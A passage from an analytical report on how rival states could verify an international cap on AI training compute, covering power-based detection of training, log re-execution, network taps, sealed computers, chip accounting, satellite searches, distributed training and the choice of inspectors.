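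Researchers tested this idea in four ways in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 kinds of work and taught a program to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. A data centre's owner controls the software that reports these readings and could forge them, so the method would need tamper-proof reporting. A cloud company monitoring its own customers would not have this problem.

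Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an external probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record the permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one meter for a whole data centre, which would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip.

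| Test | Source of the readings | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors on nine types of chip | 98.2 percent of all work classified correctly | 43 to 87 percent accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97 percent of all work classified correctly | 48 to 88 percent caught in the hardest case, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule |
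| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | At least 99.9 percent of five-second recordings flagged | The same, but without the disguise that was hardest in the other tests |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole data centre | At least 96 percent detected | At least 87 percent of the best-hidden runs caught within a day |

Disguises worked best when the program had not been trained on them. When Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises at a time out of the program's training data, it was right 92.2 percent of the time on average. But the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale training, the disguise that worked best against the simulated meter needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to get the same result. If that held for a frontier model, the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors more time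 to notice it.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed runs. Rahman and Tajdari's program mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. Kimpson's monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the rate during busy periods could be much higher. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips. A single meter for the whole building would raise about three a day if each five-minute reading had a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Inspectors could use the building's meter for routine monitoring and the probes only to follow up its alarms.

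An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might have nothing to do with AI. The monitor also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings leave out a permitted job, the monitor will usually raise an alarm whenever that job runs, and inspectors will notice the mistake. But if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, the monitor may later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording and regularly test the monitor by running training of their own.

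These results are promising but come from small experiments. The largest machines tested had eight chips, while a frontier run may use tens of thousands. The study of a whole data centre used simulated data.

A power meter's readings can expose secrets even though it does not read code or weights. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to work out a model's structure and even its weights. Negotiators could reduce the risk by having the meter take readings less often. The probe's accuracy hardly fell when Gargiulo and Kulp cut its sampling rate by a factor of 256, and the simulated meter needed only two readings a second.

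### Logs and re-execution

Power readings may show that chips trained something, but they are poor evidence of how much computation the training used. To check that, inspectors need a log in which the owner records the code, data, chips and times for each job. The owner also saves copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors then choose log entries at random and rerun part of each computation, which is known as re-execution. If running the logged code on the logged data turns one saved copy into the next, the entry is probably true.

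Inspectors need surprisingly few checks. Suppose that 1 percent of the entries are false and inspectors check 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This holds whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million. Catching rarer cheating takes more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting the false reporting.

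A single forbidden frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8 percent of a year's computation at a site with 100,000 H100s. If inspectors chose entries in proportion to the chip time they used, 50 checks would have a 98 percent chance of including that run at least once. The inspectors would still have to recognise the entry as false. If re-execution exposed only half of the false entries, the 300 checks in the first example would have a 78 percent chance of catching one, instead of 95 percent.

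An honest rerun may also fail to match. Chips round off after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Such mismatches could make an honest owner look guilty or let a cheat blame rounding. According to *A system overview*, the owner can avoid them by recording the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. The draft cites an exact reproduction of a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

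Re-execution tests whether the log is correct, but not whether it is complete. To check completeness, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors start with all the chip time available and subtract the work they have verified. In a 30-day month, 100,000 H100s provide 3 million chip-days. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of this time, 150,000 chip-days remain, and an owner who misused that much every month would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

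But a chip can be busy with a declared job and still have spare capacity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much extra work could run without a suspicious rise in power draw. They measured A100s, the generation before the H100. With power readings alone, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a coarser number format that runs faster.

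When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and the owner accepted other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. This is a large improvement, and because 5.9 percent is the worst case, a cheat might not achieve it. Still, 5.9 percent of the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days.

### Network taps and a sealed computer

A log is more convincing if the owner cannot rewrite it later. Inspectors could ensure this with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. For AI, the tap would turn the copied data into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Nobody can realistically work backwards from the hash to the data.

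The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computer. The computer confirms the match, reruns the work and shows the inspectors only whether it was permitted.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would do the first half of this job on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would also rewrite unused parts of each data packet and even out the timing, since either side could hide messages in them. A simple glass splitter would send the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner could check that only the correct hashes left the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

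The gateway would make the results of hidden training hard to send out over the network, but it would not stop the training itself, and guards would still have to prevent anyone from carrying the results out on a disk. To monitor training directly, inspectors would probably need taps on the links between chips, which carry much more data. Engineers are still testing whether the fastest optical links can work with splitters attached.

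Any channel out of the building could leak secrets, so its speed matters. Suppose that a model's weights take up one trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits, and that the owner holds the inspectors' channel to 1,000 bits per second:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 250 years

At a million bits per second, the same theft would take 93 days. A slow channel protects training methods much less well, because a million bytes of training code, which is a long program, could leave at 1,000 bits per second in a little over two hours. Inspectors' reports would therefore need a fixed format with only a few possible answers.

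### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. The groups could still answer users' questions, because text requires little bandwidth, but would struggle to train one model together.

If a model has a trillion weights and the groups must exchange two bytes per weight at each update, one exchange would take about 44 hours over a link of 100 million bits per second. A training run normally needs thousands of such exchanges. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token, or fragment of a word, takes up about 200 bytes with its packaging. The same link could therefore carry about 60,000 tokens a second.

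This method reveals very little because inspectors check the cables and never see the code. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing equipment. However, it works better for a high cap than a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴.

Developers are also learning to train with less communication. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for a future in which training across many sites is almost as efficient as training at one. Reinforcement learning is also harder to restrict in this way, because much of the work is generating text, which slow links can carry.

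### Functions built into the chips

Some AI chips already offer confidential computing. The chip keeps code and data encrypted while it works and signs a statement that identifies the program it ran. Inspectors could compare the statement with a list of permitted programs without seeing any weights or customer data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think functions like this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method.

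The chip signs its statements with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can forge them. Proposals to locate chips remotely by timing their replies to servers in known places have the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

The manufacturer is another problem, because the Chinese government would have to trust a chip designed in the United States, or the US government one designed in China. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New functions built into chips would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, whereas devices outside the chip might take only months to design and install.

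### Interviews with staff

Employees may know about work that never appeared in a log. Inspectors could question them separately and compare their answers, or offer them a safe way to report a violation. Both methods have precedents and need little preparation. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

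A hidden run is much more likely to be revealed if many people know about it. If 50 people know and each has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With ten people, it is 18 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, which is unlikely if their government threatens them. Inspectors in Iraq got only a minority of the private interviews they asked for.

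Interviews also put trade secrets at risk, since an engineer who explains what a job was for may reveal how it worked. Companies would want a lawyer or manager in the room to prevent this, but the employee might then be afraid to speak. Harack and colleagues consider such methods quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves.

### Three ways to combine the methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: functions built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer would provide its own evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, the chance of all six missing it would be less than 2 percent.

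Full independence is unlikely because one government may control the staff, the building and the electricity supply. If a single flaw defeated all three technical layers, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6 percent, which is still far better than relying on one method. The proposal draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not been peer reviewed, and many of the devices it describes do not exist yet.

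The Oxford scheme, published by Harack and colleagues in 2025, focuses on the sealed computer. Rival states would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre whose contents neither could read. Simple devices in each owner's data centre would produce hashes of the work done there. The owner would later send encrypted records to the neutral centre, which would check them against the hashes and run the agreed tests. The other side could keep its tests secret so that the owner could not prepare for them.

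Each device would do one narrow job, making it easier to inspect than an AI chip. The scheme could also use confidential computing in existing chips, either instead of these devices or alongside them. But the neutral data centre would hold every party's secrets, making it an extremely attractive target for spies.

*A system overview* describes a sealed room inside the owner's data centre, so that no secrets have to be moved. The room holds three small groups of computers. The owner trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three groups analyse the same sample, and nothing can leave the room unless their results agree. The owner and the inspector both see everything that comes out.

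The fast chips that rerun the work do not have to be trustworthy. A much simpler device gives them the inputs but not the answer the owner claimed, so a corrupted chip cannot simply repeat it. A corrupted computer could still leak one bit each time by deliberately returning a result that differs from the others, so the two sides would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate before investigating.

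The designs protect the secrets in a data centre in different ways:

| What a rival could learn | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | *A system overview* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Reruns take place on small clusters that both sides secure | Encryption protects them outside the neutral data centre | They never leave the owner's site, even encrypted |
| **Training methods** | Confidential analysis of records, and staff reports on a narrow range of topics | Only test results leave the neutral data centre | Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the sealed room |
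| **Customer data** | Monitoring covers only very large uses of computing power | The same protection as the weights | Only random samples enter the sealed room |
| **Weak points in security** | Thorough vetting of taps and sensors | Joint inspection and monitoring of the hardware | Mixed teams of inspectors who watch one another |

Information about a site's security weaknesses is the hardest secret to protect. In every design, an outsider has to check cables, devices or seals, and encryption cannot hide a building's layout from someone standing inside it. Armed forces would object most to these visits. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location.

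### Hardware that neither side trusts

Each side would have good reason to suspect equipment that the other had built or handled. According to *A system overview*, researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without altering the visible circuit. Nuclear arms-control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

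The Oxford scheme deals with this by using simple devices that rivals could jointly make using older manufacturing methods. *A system overview* describes a design in which each state can rely on its own computer. The second approach seems easier for rivals to accept, because neither has to prove that its equipment is trustworthy. But the three computers must not share a flaw, and guards must ensure that nobody replaces or alters them after installation.

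Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for a sealed computer. They let the owner prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. *A system overview* cites a test in which an A100 chip took 803 seconds to produce one proof, covering a single pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 300 proofs would take one chip about 67 hours. That is manageable, but frontier models are larger, and researchers have not yet found a practical way to include chips' rounding errors in the proofs.

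### Research hidden inside permitted work

Even perfect re-execution shows only what the chips calculated, not why. If a company used permitted inference for research that a conditional scheme such as IFP's restricts, every entry in its log could still be true.

*A system overview* suggests that AI programs inside the sealed room could read samples of the work and judge their purpose. Inspectors could also search old records again when better software became available. The method is worth testing, but a researcher's request to improve a piece of code may look just like a customer's, and text in the samples could mislead the program that reads them. The method is also more intrusive than the others because a computer would have to examine the meaning of customers' requests.

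Random checks are also much worse at finding research than a large training run. If forbidden experiments used 0.1 percent of a site's chip time, 300 checks would have only about a 26 percent chance of finding one.

### Cost and delay

Harack and colleagues estimated that rival states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A system overview* sets goals of installing the equipment within weeks or months and keeping its cost below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, ideally below 1 percent. At the H100 prices mentioned earlier, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, so the equipment would have to cost less than $310 million, and ideally less than $31 million. Nobody has built a complete system that could show whether these goals can be met.

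Inspectors also check logs after the event. A two-week run could finish before they chose their samples, so the forbidden model would already exist when they discovered it. Power monitors are much faster. Kimpson's detected hidden training after a median of three seconds. But states may want a delay, because a year-old training method is less valuable to a rival than a new one. Negotiators could agree to use power readings for quick warnings and have inspectors examine code and data later.

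Scher and Thiergart argue that broader access for inspectors can often replace technology that is not ready. If the United States and China wanted an agreement in 2027, they could count chips, install cameras, slow the links between groups of chips and interview staff. To learn what the chips had computed, they would probably have to let human inspectors see records that a sealed computer could examine in private once that technology is ready. Governments could make such visits less dangerous without new equipment by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as Harack and colleagues suggest.

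## Finding data centres and chips that were not declared

Meters, logs and sealed computers work only on chips that inspectors know about. A government could open every declared data centre to inspectors, pass every test there and still train a forbidden model somewhere else. A rival therefore also has to check that the declaration is complete. Inspectors in North Korea made a good start on this task but could not finish it. For AI, a rival could start by looking at the factories that make the chips or the buildings that house them. Either search would probably also need informants.

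### Accounting for chips from the factory onwards

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings, mainly because so few factories can make them. They count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter, whereas hundreds or thousands of data centres draw more than 5 megawatts, and most of those have no AI chips. Inspectors would record the chips leaving each plant, locate those already in use, and keep track of both. They could then check a declaration by subtraction:

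Missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips at declared sites

With perfect records, comparing the chips a company acquired with those it can account for would reveal even one missing chip. Real records are much less complete. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's servers included only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days. The gap does not prove smuggling, since chips can wait months for installation, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

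A factory could also understate its output, so inspectors would want its suppliers' records. An AI chip needs part of a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and time on a packaging line. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to calculate what a given number of chips required and compare that with estimates of supply. A company that bought memory for a million chips but reported making 800,000 would have to explain the difference.

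Outside estimates of chip sales are rough. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Estimates this rough could reveal a secret factory on Nvidia's scale, but not a missing batch of 100,000 chips. Inspectors with access to the suppliers' books could make much more accurate estimates.

Wasil and colleagues would also use customs and bank records, which might show a country importing more chips than its declared data centres need. Banks' reports of suspicious payments have exposed complex international crimes, including a bribery scheme in the early 2010s. But customs records would miss smuggled chips and those a country makes for itself.

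### How large a run the missing chips would allow

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch's later work on smuggling implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 15 million of the 22 million were new. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the recent rate according to Epoch's *AI chips*, the stock would be close to 60 million by the end of the year.

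Customs and production data suggest that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. The Chinese share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as lower bounds because so little is public, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered.

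China's own production is small beside Nvidia's. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a data graphic and not a strong source, puts Huawei's output in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 2.96 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would make only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The shortage limits China in a race, but it would reassure an inspector much less, because three months of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 22 days.

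Smuggling adds the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000. The rest depends heavily on a guess, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators notice about a quarter of what smugglers divert. A second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gave a similar total, but it relies partly on the same cases.

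Suppose American officials believed the low figure and the high one was true. They would have missed 1.3 million H100-equivalents:

1.3 million chips × 90 days = 117 million chip-days

117 million ÷ 2.9 million ≈ 40

In three months, those chips could perform about 40 times 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an upper bound, because the chips have many owners and most are presumably already in use. But a government that gathered one in twenty of the missing chips would have 65,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 45 days.

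These chips are hidden from the US government, but not necessarily from China's. Reselling them is legal in China, so the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to make a full declaration. American inspectors would still struggle to confirm that it had found them all.

### What satellites and power readings can find

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, network and cooling need electricity too. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

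100,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

10,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = 14 megawatts

The larger site uses as much electricity as about 130,000 American homes. Some aluminium smelters and steelworks use as much, but they are few and easy to recognise by their furnaces and ore deliveries. A 14-megawatt site does not stand out, because plenty of ordinary factories draw more than 10 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres already had a capacity above that level. The clusters of 5,000 chips that worry them would need only 6 or 7 megawatts.

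Satellite images can also show roughly how much computing a large site does. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can measure the cooling equipment in an image, estimate how much heat it removes, and from that estimate the site's power use and number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used this method, along with company disclosures and information about which chips were available, to size a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It estimated 170 megawatts for the computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. Because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of computing, a site that uses them is easier to spot than one with the same computing capacity that uses smuggled Nvidia chips.

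Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre they know about, but weaker evidence that they could find one its owner had tried to hide. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising for finding hidden sites, because the heat is difficult to mask even if the building is not visible. But a warm building could be a bakery or an ordinary data centre, and a state could put its chips somewhere that already uses a lot of power.

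A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s uses about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity, whether 100,000 chips do it in a month or 10,000 do it in ten months. That is about as much as 10,000 homes use in a year, which is far too little to notice in national statistics. To detect the run from electricity records, an inspector would need readings from the right substation.

### Informants, spies and short-notice visits

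Insiders can reveal a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that their information leads to. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. This is good evidence that rewards encourage people to report companies, but a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret state project to a rival would risk prison or worse.

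Baker and colleagues are as unsure about national intelligence as about whistleblowers, and the nuclear record is mixed. An Iranian opposition group and Western governments exposed the plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA missed Iraq's secret enrichment before 1991. Those programmes lasted years, which gave spies time to find them. A hidden training run may last only weeks, though collecting the chips and preparing the site would take much longer.

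Inspectors who visit a building at short notice can establish whether it contains even a few AI chips, but they need to know which building to visit. If one of 500 large data centres hid a forbidden cluster, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have a 4 percent chance of finding it. If a satellite image or an informant narrowed the search to 20 buildings, they could visit them all. Some of those buildings would house classified government networks, and Scher and Thiergart expect access to them to be politically difficult.

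### Training spread over many small sites

Undeclared data centres and chips are harder to find if no site has to be large. Slow links normally keep distant chips from training one model together. In low-communication training, however, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes. This can work over ordinary internet connections because the sites exchange data less often and compress what they send.

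Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind. It trained a model with 72.7 billion weights using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the cap that Scher and colleagues propose and about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. Google has trained larger models across several data centres, but over fast private links between big, conspicuous sites.

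Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much further a determined developer could go. In the simulator, a training run spread across sites too small to appear on any proposed register can pass 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. At 10²⁵, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would in one place. The model is also worse, partly because the limited memory at each site restricts the model's size. Rahman calculates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

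The simulator's efficiency estimates come mostly from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many. He also assumes the developer has plenty of fresh training data and up to two years, though he finds that six months would be enough to pass the thresholds. His result is convincing for 10²⁴ FLOP, because a public training run has already used half that much compute, but it is speculative for 10²⁶.

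Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because the volumes are ordinary and encryption hides the contents. He expects more from chip registers, since a run spread across sites needs more chips, and from limits on how much memory an unregistered site may have. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that such a memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites. Rahman works at MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

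MIRI concludes that a secret network would probably not stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician might talk. This is persuasive for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes almost 5,000 sites in Rahman's simulation even without the memory limit. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only a few dozen sites. Even five times as many would be fewer than 200, and a government could staff those with people it trusted.

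### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate cited earlier. The work that chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to figures that Scher and Thiergart quote. Together, these trends cut the power needed for the same result by a factor of almost five each year. The table starts with a model that takes 100,000 H100s 29 days to train and assumes that both trends continue.

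| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100-equivalents for a 29-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 6 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 1.3 megawatts |

Within two years, the run shrinks from a size that satellites can find to one that they probably cannot, and it is no longer forbidden under a cap of 10²⁶. By then, a developer using the full cap could train a model that would take nine times as much computation today.

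The threefold rate is a 2024 estimate from a period of unrestricted research. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow the improvement in algorithms to 50 percent a year, so a threefold fall would take nearly three years. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems that do AI research could instead speed up the improvement.

Negotiators could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller sites. If pooled gaming computers became good enough for training, inspectors might have to monitor equipment in people's homes. Without a treaty, the biggest developers benefit from better algorithms too, so a small secret project stays behind them. A cap removes much of that protection, because the side that complies cannot use its larger stock of chips to stay ahead.

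### Counting chips and counting uranium

Chips are easier to count than uranium in some ways, because each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Uranium moves through an enrichment plant as a gas, and small measurement errors add up over the years, as they did in South Africa's records. Advanced chips are also harder to make in secret, because they require a very large factory and many specialised suppliers, whereas Iran could build an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

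Uranium and plutonium leave better evidence than AI chips do. Inspectors could tell from the dust in North Korea's glove boxes when the plant had run, but a room that once held AI chips looks like any other server room after they are removed. Thousands of companies also have a legitimate use for AI chips, whereas few people have one for highly enriched uranium.

Chips also wear out. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training one model on 16,384 H100s, according to figures quoted by Rahman. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 17,000 failures a year. Many of these failures would not destroy a chip, but inspectors would need to see the chips that were destroyed, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken.

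A count of chips would have to be very accurate to rule out a hidden training run. About 7,900 H100s, or 0.04 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If China then had about 2 million H100-equivalents, a count that missed 1 percent would leave out 20,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. If the United States had about 16 million, missing 1 percent would leave out 160,000, enough to do it in 18 days. Equally accurate counts would therefore give China more reason to worry than the United States, though discussions of hidden chips usually focus on China.

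AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. That is plausible for inspectors inside known laboratories and data centres. But Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide many clusters of 5,000 chips at unknown sites if it already had the chips. MIRI is confident largely because it expects governments to find nearly all existing chips when an agreement starts, leaving few to hide.

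The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many chips a state could keep off the register. Chips sold before tracking began are the hardest to find, and they can work for several years. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking chips now, before there is an agreement to enforce. If recent growth rates continue, chips sold in 2026 will provide more than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year.

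## Who would inspect, and what would follow a suspected violation

A warm building in a satellite image or an odd reading on a power meter does not prove a violation of a training limit. Someone has to decide whether to send inspectors, choose who goes, and judge what they find. The rivals could do this themselves, or give some of the work to an international body, national AI institutes, or private evaluators inside the companies. Even an inspector both sides accept is of little use if the accused side can block the visit.

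### The possible inspectors

Past treaties give some idea of whom governments choose as inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using an Uppsala University database. In treaties between two states, the inspectors came from the parties themselves 95 percent of the time. In treaties among many states, they came from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Two states can easily arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred states would form 4,950 pairs. A single organisation can inspect them all, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political.

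These figures show what governments chose but don't measure how well it worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate, but they assume a treaty with many members. A limit on training would probably begin with the United States and China, and in nearly all the precedents involving two rivals, each inspected the other. Each government would believe its own inspectors, but those inspectors would also see the secrets its rival most wanted to protect.

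An international body could keep more of those secrets, but it would depend on its members for money. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors, was running out of funds in October 2026 because members, particularly the United States, had not paid on time. Its director-general warned that it might have to cut core activities, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. A state could therefore weaken an AI inspectorate by not paying on time, even if it allowed every inspection.

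An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff than a chemical weapons one. Inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Matching that for 100 inspectors would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. The higher figure is about a tenth of the price of 100,000 H100s, so governments could afford it if they were willing to exceed their usual pay scales. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. A similar rule for AI inspectors would regularly send people who had seen a rival's data centres back to the job market.

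An AI inspectorate would also have to revise its methods much more often than the OPCW does, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Chemical weapons have changed little, so the OPCW still largely uses its 1997 procedures.

The IAEA already knows how to use seals and cameras, and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But its staff are experts in nuclear material, and it would bring its dispute with Iran into AI inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving it the job.

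National AI institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, know the technology well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that governments first audit their own data centres, and that an international agency then check whether each country's system met a common standard. Countries that failed would lose access to advanced chips. This would give countries that import their chips a strong incentive to comply, but the United States a weak one, because it controls much of the supply. China would also have little reason to believe an American institute's report on an American company unless Chinese inspectors could check it.

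### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state must give inspectors access to establish the relevant facts, though it may protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, so an accused state cannot block it alone.

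No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention when Trapp (2019) reviewed the record in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and there is no sign of a request since. In July 2025 the OPCW was still reporting to its members on its readiness to carry one out (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, OPCW, 2025). That October its director-general reminded them that only states, not OPCW staff, can start an investigation (OPCW, 2025). In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. As a remedy, it asked the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

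One reason is the political risk of making a formal accusation, especially against a state with a powerful ally. Another is that a badly conducted inspection could discredit the procedure. States also usually had easier options. In 2014, amid new reports of chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW's director-general obtained the Syrian government's consent for two special teams. Trapp explains that this avoided a confrontation, but it limited the teams to what Syria, and later Russia, would support and made it easier for critics to call them biased.

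In 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council told staff to inspect any Syrian site that a member linked to the weapons programme, unless the director-general thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council kept no power to stop such an inspection, yet no member ever asked for one, so voting rules were not the main obstacle in Syria.

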